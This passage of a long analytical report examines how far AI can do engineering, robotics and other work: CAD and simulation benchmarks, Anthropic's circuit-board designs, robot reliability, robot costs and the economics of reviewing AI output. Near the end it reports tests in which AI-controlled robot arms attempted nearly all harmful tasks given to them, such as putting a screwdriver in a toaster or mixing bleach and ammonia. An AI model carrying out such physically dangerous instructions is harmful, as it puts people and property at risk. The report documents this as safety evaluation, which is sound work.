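In *GOPR-CAD*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving the model a set of ready-made operations. The model chooses and links operations, and ordinary software turns the result into a shape. The system got the structure right for 82.7 percent of 300 standard parts. That would be impressive for a sketching aid but is too low for designing a machine. If a machine had ten such parts and the errors were independent, all ten would be right only about 15 percent of the time (0.827¹⁰ ≈ 0.15).

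*Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested many models on 97 design problems. The four best scored between 0.885 and 0.890 out of 1 overall, and produced a valid 3D shape in 96 of the 97 cases. Checking that a shape is valid is much easier than checking that it is the right one. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses small programs to test whether a part meets the geometric requirements in the prompt. Models that used these tests while designing did better than existing methods, just as coding agents benefit from being able to run tests.

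All these tests begin after someone has decided what the part should look like. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), which has 600 examples, specifies each part so fully that only one answer is correct. If a customer asks only for a way to hold a motor in place, dozens of different brackets might work. Client projects, like the CAD and architecture work in the Remote Labor Index, leave more of these choices to the designer.

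### Simulating flow and stress

To simulate the flow of air around a car, an engineer divides the space into small cells, specifies the conditions at the edges, chooses equations for turbulence, and has a computer solve the equations. *CFDLLMBench* (2025) tests models on answering graduate-level questions about fluid dynamics, writing code to solve flow problems, and setting up simulations in OpenFOAM, a widely used free program.

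*A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that a coding agent could simulate a simple case, two-dimensional flow around a single obstacle, and could often use OpenFOAM's detailed error messages to fix its mistakes without help. In *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research* (2026), an agent called FlamePilot succeeded on 7 of 16 harder cases written by experts (43.8 percent), up from a previous best of 4 (25 percent). With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for FlamePilot's success rate runs from about 23 to 67 percent.

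*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) compares nine benchmarks of simulation agents, some of which are even smaller. One has 8 tasks adapted from OpenFOAM's official tutorials, which may well have been in a model's training data. This benchmark counts a simulation as successful if it runs and a language model approves the result. Only one of the OpenFOAM benchmarks compares the calculated speeds and pressures with a reference solution, which is a much better test.

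Some companies want to replace part of the simulation. The Standard's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* describes Accelerated Understanding, a start-up that uses neural operators, which are networks trained to predict how physical quantities change in space and time. Once trained, they can estimate a result without solving the equations step by step. The company claims that a single model could serve chip design, weather forecasting and robotics. Engineers would still need ordinary simulations or experiments to find where its estimates are wrong.

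### Three devices designed by Claude

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had designed a speakerphone, a home voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet. According to Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, the model received a short request for each device, such as one for a disc-shaped speakerphone with microphones, Bluetooth and a built-in antenna. It then wrote the specifications, drew the circuits, placed the components, routed the copper tracks, designed a 3D-printable case and wrote the software. Anthropic says that each board was ready to manufacture in less than a day and that the engineers who built the prototypes didn't have to correct any circuits.

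Anthropic's partner in the project was Diode Computers, a circuit board maker with which it has a commercial relationship. The two had already worked on this problem with the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* describes. According to Anthropic, earlier models rarely checked their own work, even when their placement of the components clearly made it impossible to finish the connections. Over the past year, Diode used those models to design many boards that were 95 percent complete but useless. Fable 5.2 detected such problems and changed its plan. On the speakerphone, it moved signals to different pins on two chips so that the tracks under the touch controls wouldn't cross.

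This is good evidence of progress, because a badly designed board usually doesn't work, even if it looks convincing on a screen. But a vendor ran the demonstration and chose the devices. menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques* points out that Diode's engineers built and tested the prototypes, and that the devices haven't been through electrical validation, heat tests, antenna tuning or certification. A company would have to complete these four steps before selling them.

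The table compares four results with earlier ones.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | New result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID2Graph OPEN100 | Find the connections in P&ID images after training only on artificial ones | About 33% | 63.8% | Prasad and Mahapatra |
| FoamBench-Advanced | Set up and run 16 flow simulations | 25% | 43.8% | FlamePilot's developers |
| PCB Gym | Place components and route connections on circuit boards | 25% (Fable 5) | 69% (Fable 5.2) | Anthropic and Diode |
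| BenchCAD 2.1 | Rebuild parts, assemblies and boards from drawings and images | 65% (best earlier Claude model) | 83.5% (Fable 5.2) | Anthropic |

Nobody has independently confirmed the two results for Fable 5.2, and PCB Gym is Diode's internal test. Anthropic says the BenchCAD score is nearly double Fable 5.1's. The 65 percent in the table, from thezvi, is a fairer baseline because it is the score of the best earlier Claude model.

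### Project Prometheus

The most ambitious claim comes from Prometheus, a start-up that Jeff Bezos runs with the physicist Vik Bajaj. In June it raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation to build what it calls an "artificial general engineer" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation to build AI*). At a conference on 17 November, Bezos said its system takes 12 hours to design analogue chips, radio equipment or valves that would take a team of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. The team's work would add up to 5 to 15 years of one person's time.

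The public has no way to check this. 宇航猿 (2026) reports in *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI* that the company's website gives almost no product details and that Blue Origin, Bezos's space company, is testing the tools privately on two projects. Bezos didn't say how often the 12-hour designs work, or how much of the original six to nine months was spent building and testing prototypes, which software can't do in 12 hours.

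Bezos also argues that engineering requires specialised models, because nobody becomes a gymnast by reading a thousand books about gymnastics (HotNews.ro, *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice*). If Anthropic's account of its circuit boards is accurate, they are evidence against this, since Fable 5.2 is a general-purpose model. Circuit boards may be an easy case, though, because manufacturers publish detailed documentation for their chips, and software can check whether every connection is in place. It is harder to learn from text about a valve that has to survive ten years of corrosive gas.

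### Private data and physical tests

Companies treat plant drawings and failed designs as secrets, so AI developers can't collect them the way they collect public code. Data on shapes alone is easier to get. According to *ExpConCAD* (2026), one popular dataset has about 600,000 training pairs of descriptions and shapes, based on roughly 150,000 CAD models. But language and vision models generated the descriptions, and a shape doesn't record why an engineer chose it. Private data is a smaller obstacle for a developer with an industrial partner. For example, Ur Rehman of Diode says customers use the company's boards in planes and robots, and Diode knows which designs failed.

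Physical tests are slow and expensive, and AI companies are trying to speed them up. Prometheus has leased a 100,000-square-foot site in Oakland, apparently for manufacturing, and wants its system to learn from physical experiments, according to *Bezos Bawa Ambisi AI ke Dunia Fisik* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a standard that lets agents operate laboratory and factory instruments, and says connecting these instruments can take weeks or months today. Long tests, such as checking whether a reactor cracks after five years, will still be expensive with either approach.

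Simulators are the best reason to expect fast progress despite these obstacles. They give an agent automatic feedback, as tests do in programming, and let it try hundreds of designs in the time a workshop takes to make one. In the ammonia project, rerunning the simulation after a change took 72 seconds. Simulators should help most with flowsheets, shapes and circuit layouts, where they model most of what matters.

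A simulator tests a design only against the physics and assumptions built into it. The agents' own tools recommended certain equations for the high-pressure gas in the ammonia loop, but the simulator couldn't run them, so the agents used others and recorded the substitution. If the substitutes are inaccurate for this mixture, the simulation will give the same wrong answer every time. Automatic feedback also helps little with hazard reviews, which partly concern events nobody thought to simulate.

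### Who signs the design

Engineering codes assume that a person has taken responsibility for a design. Schweidtmann points out that nobody has taken responsibility if one AI agent drafts the design and another accepts it. He argues that the profession needs rules on who may approve a design made by AI, what record of the agent's work the approver must cite, and which automatic checks a certifying body will accept.

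American states require licensed engineers to seal many designs that affect the public, such as those for bridges and buildings, but most exempt many engineers who design products for their employer. A manufacturer could therefore use AI to design a bracket without any change to licensing law, although it would still be liable if the bracket broke and hurt someone.

Review may also become harder to do well. Junior engineers learn much of their judgment from routine checks and calculations, and agents are taking over that work. Schweidtmann suggests having juniors challenge the agents' designs instead. This might teach them as much, but nobody has tried it for long enough to know.

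Even if the law didn't require a signature, a fertiliser company couldn't sensibly build the Rotterdam plant from the agents' documents, because the relief valves' capacity is unknown and no team has examined the HAZOP. The signature means that someone has done a check that AI has not been shown to do reliably. If AI has to do the whole job, this keeps most, and perhaps all, of America's 1.8 million engineering jobs out of the seventy percent for now, including those in companies where nobody has to sign anything.

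## Robots and manual work

Software alone is unlikely to bring AI to seventy percent of jobs. AI would also have to do some of the work in fields such as construction, cleaning and healthcare, and most of that work requires a body. In the best recent test on a real robot arm, a general AI model completed 96 percent of attempts at simple tabletop tasks, but it took minutes to do what a person does in seconds. The robots that companies use are faster, but each does only a few tasks.

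### From fixed motions to learned ones

A programmed industrial robot repeats a fixed motion. An engineer sets the positions the arm passes through, and the factory delivers every part to the same place. The robot can then weld the same seam for years, more precisely than a person could. But if a car door arrives two centimetres too far left, a robot without extra sensors will weld the wrong spot. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2025) notes that factory robots have stayed single-purpose for decades and done well only in perfect settings. A hotel cleaner, by contrast, has to deal with a different mess in every room.

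A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup in the sink. The network receives the instruction and the latest images, and outputs a short sequence of positions and rotations for the gripper. The robot carries out these movements, takes new images and repeats the process until the cup is in the sink.

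Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces how these models developed. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to work out how to pick up the rag. The next year, Google researchers took a model that could already handle text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and gave only one to three commands a second. An arm moving at half a metre a second would travel at least 17 centimetres between commands.

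Later models are smaller and faster. π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while outsiders estimate that the largest general models have trillions. The smaller models know less about the world, however, and are worse at planning.

Most of their training comes from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely while a computer records the images and movements. Let oₜ be the images at time t, ℓ the instruction, aₜ the movement the person made, and π the network. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to minimise the total error:

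Σₜ ‖aₜ − π(oₜ, ℓ)‖²

The network learns to copy the person's movements when it receives similar pictures. But the demonstrations mostly show the task going well. If the gripper drifts a centimetre off course, the pictures no longer look like the training data, so the next movement is likely to be worse.

Developers therefore also use other kinds of data. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't record how hard a hand squeezes or how a robot's joints should move. Simulation allows millions of attempts, which are useful as long as the simulated physics is accurate. A robot can also practise and learn from its own mistakes. Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that practice on real robots more than doubled the speed of work on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

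### How well the specialised models work

Outsiders have tested very few of the best American robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that companies such as Generalist, Skild and Figure publish videos and blog posts but don't release their models. Google said in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model more than doubled the performance of rivals on a test of unfamiliar situations, but Google ran the test itself. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild both showed models that could do a task after a single human demonstration. In one video, Generalist's GEN-1.5 had to put a block in a bowl covered with paper and removed the paper first without being told to, but such videos don't show how often a robot fails.

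The main exception is Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which the company released openly in 2025. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it and nine other models on 18 real tasks, such as hanging up mugs, plugging in a charger and packing a backpack. They trained each model on 100 demonstrations of every task, then gave it ten attempts at each. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8 percent. It stacked bowls in six of its ten attempts but never hung up the mugs.

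People who operated the same robots remotely succeeded every time, which shows that the arms, grippers and cameras were good enough for all 18 tasks. The robots lacked the ability to control that hardware.

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. In July 2026, the best of 30 models succeeded in 8.8 percent of attempts, while human operators succeeded in 76 percent. The models coped especially badly with change. One model's average score on a group of tasks fell from 22 points out of 100 to 1.6 when the researchers varied the lighting, clutter, background and objects, all of which normally vary in a home or a shop.

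### General models that control robots

Until recently, general models such as Claude and GPT were much worse than specialised ones at controlling robots directly. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, its best model succeeded 5.5 percent of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, while a specialised model scored 86 percent. Anthropic also found that general models needed a separate, pretrained network for movement to control a humanoid, though newer models were getting better at directing the robot through it.

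OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent company that tests robots, found that the model could put a block in a bowl 95 percent of the time, up from 5 percent for Claude Fable 5.

The strongest evidence from a real robot comes from Apple. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm with three cameras. The model writes a short program to read the cameras and move the arm, looks at the result, and writes the next program. The researchers gave it no ready-made routines for grasping or pushing, and no training on the tasks.

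Opus 5.5 and two specialised robot models, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, each attempted 12 tasks nine times. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of its 108 attempts, FLUX 3 Action in 49 and π0.5 in 30. When asked to put all the tools except the hammer in a bin, the specialised models sometimes picked up the hammer.

Opus 5.5 also solved problems nobody had prepared it for. In one task it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on top of a bin and too wide for the gripper. The model dragged the plate up against the bin, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

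The comparison favours Opus 5.5 in two ways. When the arm hit something and stopped, Opus 5.5 could reset it and continue, while the same error ended the other models' attempts. Without resets, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 attempts, or 87 percent, which is still far ahead. The specialised models also had not been trained on these tasks, as they normally would be in a factory.

Opus 5.5's main weakness was speed. Its successful attempts took an average of 280 seconds, and the robot stood still for 211 of those seconds while the model was processing. FLUX took an average of 44 seconds on the tasks it completed, although these were generally easier. On the simplest task, putting a puzzle cube to the left of a bowl, both models succeeded in all nine of their attempts, but FLUX took 20 seconds and Opus 5.5 took 94.

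| System | Task | Trained on the task? | Successes | Average time | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 18 tasks for two real arms | Yes | 12.8% | | Chen and colleagues |
| People operating the robots | The same 18 tasks | | 100% | | Chen and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 12 tabletop tasks for a real arm | No | 27.8% | 62 seconds | Bagherieh and colleagues |
| FLUX 3 Action | The same 12 tasks | No | 45.4% | 44 seconds | Bagherieh and colleagues |
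| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same 12 tasks | No | 96.3% | 280 seconds | Bagherieh and colleagues |

### Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Hindustan Times gives scores of 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Fable 5.2 beat the other general models that used the same harness and most systems built for robots. The best entry on RoboDojo's own leaderboard on 6 November scored higher, at 68.9 percent.

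This is remarkable progress for a benchmark on which the best result in July was 8.8 percent. But Anthropic tested its own model, and an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. When GPT-6 Astra briefly led the leaderboard, it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, and badly on tasks that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Understanding Robots concludes that the model might not have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision tasks.

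The harness also matters a great deal. In Apple's tests, Opus 5.5 succeeded in only 26.4 percent of RoboDojo attempts when it started from scratch. The researchers then let it practise each task up to 48 times and keep notes and useful code. They repeated this process five times for each task and used the notes from the most successful run. Opus 5.5's success rate on new layouts rose to 84.1 percent, although the model itself hadn't changed. In one task, it had to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. It compared a failed attempt with a successful one and worked out that the tile had to be the right way up, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.

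A robot that practises could be very useful in a job, since new employees practise too. But 48 failures, which cost nothing with a simulated tile, would be expensive with a customer's china.

Simulation also leaves out much of what makes manual work hard. RoboDojo's simulation pauses while a model computes its next action, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage as it would be in a real kitchen, where the pan keeps heating. Simulated objects have only the weight and friction that a programmer gave them, and simulated motors don't wear out. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes a set of Robocurve tests on real arms in which 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Y Combinator, which backs Robocurve, warns that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real robots.

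Even in simulation, results depend heavily on the robot's body. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test that Artificial Analysis published on 25 November. Nine general models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 and Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. All nine models could walk the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms, without using the fingers.

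Dishwasher is one of the 22 jobs on Nilsson's list, and it is hardly the most demanding of them.

### How reliable a robot has to be

A success rate that sounds excellent in a test can be too low to be useful at work, because manual jobs repeat the same action so often. If each of n picks succeeds with probability p, the expected number of failures is n(1 − p). A warehouse robot might pick up 500 items an hour, or 4,000 in an eight-hour shift.

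| Success rate | Failures per hour | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 96.3% (Opus 5.5 in Apple's test) | 18.5 | 148 |
| 99% | 5 | 40 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 99.975% | 0.125 | 1 |

A robot that makes 500 attempts an hour with a 99 percent success rate fails an average of five times an hour. To average one failure in an eight-hour shift, it needs a success rate of 99.975 percent. Even then, only about 37 percent of shifts would pass without a failure (0.99975⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

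How serious a failure is depends on what happens next. If the robot drops a tin and picks it up again, it loses a few seconds, but a dropped jar of sauce might stop the whole line. If a person has to walk over and spend a minute on each failure, a robot with 99 percent reliability takes up five minutes of that person's time every hour, so one person could look after at most 12 robots. At 99.975 percent, the limit would be 480, as long as the robots didn't all fail at once.

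Existing tests are too small to show this kind of reliability. If a robot succeeded in all 108 attempts of a test like Apple's, we could be 95 percent confident only that its true success rate was above about 97.3 percent. To show a rate of 99.975 percent with the same confidence, it would need to succeed about 12,000 times in a row. When the start-up Pantograph tested two models on six robots, 160 attempts took a day and a half. At that pace, 12,000 attempts would take nearly four months.

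A company that already uses robots can collect this evidence much faster, since one robot making 500 picks an hour completes 12,000 in three shifts. So the most useful evidence on reliability is probably in companies' private records.

### Robots at work

Warehouses have the most robots outside factories. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these robots carry shelves or carts across floors designed for them, which is easier than handling thousands of different products. Humanoid robots have started with similar work. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic containers at a warehouse in Georgia.

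One of the best-documented factory deployments of humanoid robots is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot company Figure reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding over more than 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Figure's target was to place more than 99 percent of the parts correctly in each shift, without anyone stepping in. At that rate, a robot that just reached 99 percent would still misplace about seven parts in a ten-hour shift. The robots also did only one task at one station, while a factory worker can usually move to another station when someone is ill.

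Homes are harder for robots because each one is different and people generally don't rearrange them to suit a robot. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO at $20,000. When NEO can't do a chore, a 1X employee can operate it remotely with the customer's permission. In a demonstration for the *Wall Street Journal* that month, a person controlled everything the robot did, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

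A robot under remote control doesn't count towards the job-share threshold, because a person is still doing the work. Remote control may change who does the work, since the operator can live in a country with lower wages. It also produces demonstrations for training, which is partly why companies accept the expense.

Robots can run into problems in new places that tests miss. Understanding Robots describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on nearly every surface but failed on one very high-friction, textured carpet. Fetch Robotics had simulated its warehouse robots on the assumption that workers would always walk to the nearest robot, but they didn't, and the system performed much worse as a result. Some of Agility's older robots shut down when they crouched because a chip had slowly bent out of position.

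### What a robot costs per hour

A robot's hourly cost includes its price spread over its working life, maintenance and electricity, computing, and the time of the people who help it. If P is the price, L the number of hours it lasts, m the hourly cost of maintenance and electricity, k the hourly cost of computing, w the helper's wage and s the share of the helper's time that the robot uses, then:

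Cost per hour = P/L + m + k + sw

We then have to divide the robot's hourly cost by its speed relative to a person's. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts 6,000 hours, needs $2 an hour for maintenance and electricity, runs a small model at negligible cost, and shares a $20-an-hour remote helper with three other robots. It costs $3.33 + $2 + $5, or $10.33 an hour. If it works half as fast as a person, an hour's worth of human work costs $20.67, more than the roughly $17 an hour that American home health and personal care aides earn. In this example, the employer would save more by doubling the robot's speed than by getting the robot for free.

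When a general model controls a robot directly, the main cost is computing. Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. According to Laurente-Ticong, the model succeeded in five of ten attempts, typically in 16.6 minutes, and the computing cost $164.34 per attempt. Robocurve then improved the control software so that the model could change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model then succeeded in all ten attempts, typically in four minutes, at $12.72 each.

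Better software cut the cost thirteenfold, but $12.72 for every four minutes is still about $190 an hour. A person on an aide's wage who stood the bottles up in ten seconds would cost about five cents. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year. If that continued, the computing cost would reach five cents in about two and a half years. The robot would also have to become much faster, but the two problems overlap because running the model takes most of the time and money.

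### How fast companies could build robots

A few robots that worked reliably in many different places would be enough to show that AI can do manual jobs. Reaching seventy percent requires AI to do 12.6 million jobs in construction, cleaning, healthcare and similar fields, and employers would need about 6.3 million robots to replace those workers, if each robot worked two shifts and was as fast as a person.

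The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. Reaching 6.3 million at that rate would take nearly 12 years, even if every robot went to the United States and could do the work. The research company Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If that number doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 6.3 million in 2033, and if it tripled, in 2031. These calculations ignore robots that break and assume that manufacturers could get enough motors and gears and find enough buyers. Car makers already build tens of millions of vehicles a year, so factories could probably produce robots in such numbers eventually if the robots were worth buying.

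### The dispute over dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in September 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which let a person feel when a glass is starting to slip or a screw has caught its thread, and a camera records almost none of this. Brooks pointed out that companies that train speech recognition have decades of experience in capturing sound, but nobody has comparable experience in recording touch.

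The shortage of data goes beyond touch. Fu (2026) observes in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* that language models improved by training on large, diverse collections of data, while robot data is expensive and robots don't yet benefit from scale in the same way. The real-world demonstrations for RoboDojo total about 18 hours, less than the first three days on the job for a new worker, who also brings a lifetime of experience handling objects.

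Optimists reply that robots may not need much robot data if general models can transfer what they know from elsewhere. Apple's results support this view. When the researchers changed only the model in their harness, success on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, rose from 35.2 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 82.8 percent with Opus 5.5, released less than a year later. Their robot had no sense of touch, but when its arm stopped short of a target, the model inferred that there was a shelf outside the cameras' view and approached from a different angle.

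The people who operated RoboDojo's robots completed every task, though they presumably felt little of what the grippers touched. This is evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's argument, since it shows that people can do a lot of manual work with sight and good judgment. But the researchers had chosen tasks that these robots could do, so we can't infer much from the results about tasks such as threading a needle or finding a vein.

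Fast reactions may be a bigger obstacle than touch. A model that needs several seconds to think can't catch a falling cup, and Apple's system can't change a movement once it has begun. Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude tried to make a robot dog push a beach ball back to its starting point. Claude got the dog behind the ball but couldn't correct the dog's course well enough as the ball rolled. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that general models won't simply take over robotics, because they are too slow and too large to run on the robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. A large model could also plan while a small one controls the movement, or the large model's successes could become training data for the small one.

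Low hardware prices support the optimists' case. Robocurve's arms cost $2,999 each, and in 2025 the Chinese company Unitree, which had sold a full-size humanoid for about $90,000, offered a smaller one for under $6,000. Cheap robots make it easier to collect data and test new software, but they also tend to be weaker and, as the overheated arms suggest, less durable.

Cheaper parts will not as easily make robots safe near people. Brooks advises keeping at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid, because it stores a lot of energy to keep its balance and can injure someone if it falls. A robot could also do something dangerous without falling. Robocurve asked three models to carry out harmful tasks with real arms, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster or pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll, Fable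 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials. In Artificial Analysis's simulation, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

These problems matter most in care work, which includes the largest occupation in the United States. Home health aides help frail people wash, dress and get out of bed. The person being lifted may move without warning, and a mistake can break their hip. Mistakes in stacking shelves and packing boxes usually do less harm, and employers can arrange the workplace to suit the machine, so warehouse jobs will probably count towards the seventy percent well before care jobs do. Nobody has yet shown a robot doing all of a care job or all of a warehouse job.

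## From a task done to a job replaced

AI can do a task well and still not replace the person who used to do it. Someone has to check the result, correct any errors, fit it into the rest of the work, and take responsibility if it fails. About a fifth of American firms now use AI, but the clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists dispute even that.

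### What checking costs

An employer who gives a task to AI pays for the AI and for someone to review its work. If the reviewer rejects the work, the employer also has to pay a person to do the task. Let a be the cost of the AI, r the cost of the review, h the cost of having a person do the task, and p the chance that the AI's work is acceptable. Using AI saves money when:

a + r + (1 − p)h < h

This simplifies to:

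p > (a + r) ÷ h

If the AI costs $50, the review $100 and a person $600, the AI's success rate, p, has to be above 25 percent for the employer to save money. At exactly 25 percent, the employer spends $150 on every task and another $600 for a person to do the three out of four that the AI fails. That averages $600 per task, the same as not using AI. At the 41.3 percent that Anthropic reports for freelance projects, the average would be about $502. At the July 2026 rate of 15.8 percent, it would be about $655.

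The result depends heavily on the cost of the review:

| Cost of review | Lowest p at which AI saves money | Average cost per task if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 12% | $310 |
| $100 | 25% | $390 |
| $250 | 50% | $540 |
| $400 | 75% | $690 |
| $550 | Never saves money | $840 |

If the AI were free and the review still cost $100, the break-even point would fall only from 25 to 17 percent. If the review were free instead, it would fall to 8 percent. Even a perfect AI would cost $150 a task if someone reviewed all its work.

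*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark, applied this formula to the benchmark's 220 public tasks. On average, a person's work cost $361 per task and a review cost $86. GPT-5 could produce a draft for less than a dollar, about 1/474 of the cost of a person's work. But experts preferred its work only 39 percent of the time. After paying people to review every draft and redo the ones that fell short, the employer would spend an average of about $307 per task, a saving of 15 percent. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of comparisons, the employer would have lost money. GPT-5.2 Pro later won 60 percent. If reviewing its work cost the same, the average would be about $230 plus the model's fees, a saving of roughly a third.

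These calculations understate AI's usefulness in some ways. Work that loses to an expert's may still be usable, and when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". People can also repair a bad draft instead of starting again. In the $600 example, if a repair cost half as much as doing the task from scratch, AI would save money even if every draft needed repair. Supervisors often check people's work too, so employers already pay some of the cost of review.

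The formula is too generous to AI in another way, because it assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Acemoglu has dictated his writing since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, one version of his software advertised 99 percent accuracy, but an error in the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email. At that rate, a 200-word email would contain two wrong words on average, and he can't know in advance where the errors will be.

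Suppose the reviewer misses a share m of the bad work, and each missed mistake later costs c. The average cost becomes:

a + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mc]

In the $600 example, with p at 60 percent and a reviewer who misses one bad result in ten, the employer spends $366 a task up front. That is less than the $390 it would spend with a perfect reviewer, because it doesn't pay to redo the work when a mistake is missed. But 4 percent of tasks now go out with a mistake. If each mistake costs more than $5,850 to deal with later, the employer would have been better off without AI. A wrong colour on a slide costs much less than that, but a wrong dose of medicine can cost far more. On GDPval, raters classed about 3 percent of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

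People also make mistakes, so AI should be judged by how many extra mistakes get through when it is used. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) suggests reporting how long a mistake can take to deal with before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more mistakes per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if a mistake takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 ÷ 0.03).

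Lijo also calculates how long a worker should spend checking each draft. In his example, a mistake takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if nobody finds it in time. Further checking stops being worth the time when about 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with a mistake. Reaching that point takes about 18 minutes per draft if 30 percent of drafts contain a mistake, 12 minutes if 10 percent do, and 1 minute if 1 percent do. So a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't make the finished product more accurate, until so few of its drafts contain mistakes that checking them isn't worth the time. To be 95 percent confident that an AI has reached that point, the employer would have to check 352 of its drafts on that kind of task and find no mistakes.

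Workers who trust the AI too much seem more productive than they are. If they believe mistakes are a tenth as common as they really are, they can save about 12 minutes a task but lose the employer 33.5 minutes overall. Lijo tested this part of the model with an AI reviewer that checked short reports against company filings. When given a tenth of the drafts' true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of reports, compared with none.

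That experiment used a single AI model, so we can learn little about people from it. Lijo cites another experiment, in which consultants with AI were 25 percent faster than those without it on tasks that suited AI. On a task the researchers had chosen because AI did it badly, the consultants with AI were again faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or not bothered to check because little depended on the answer.

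### Weak links

The tasks in a job also depend on each other. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes production in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although its thousands of other components worked. Leaving out the term for capital and a scaling factor, the model says that the expected value of the product is:

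Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the value produced if all n tasks are done perfectly, and each q is the share of that value that remains given how well one of the tasks is done. A low q on one task lowers the value of the work on all the others, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one.

The benefit of automating one task depends on how well the others go. Suppose a report takes ten steps and is worth $1,000 if every step is done right and nothing otherwise. AI raises the chance of getting one step right from 95 to 100 percent. If the other nine steps each have a 99 percent chance of going right, the improvement is worth about $46 on average. If they each have an 80 percent chance, it's worth about $7, because at least one of them will probably go wrong anyway.

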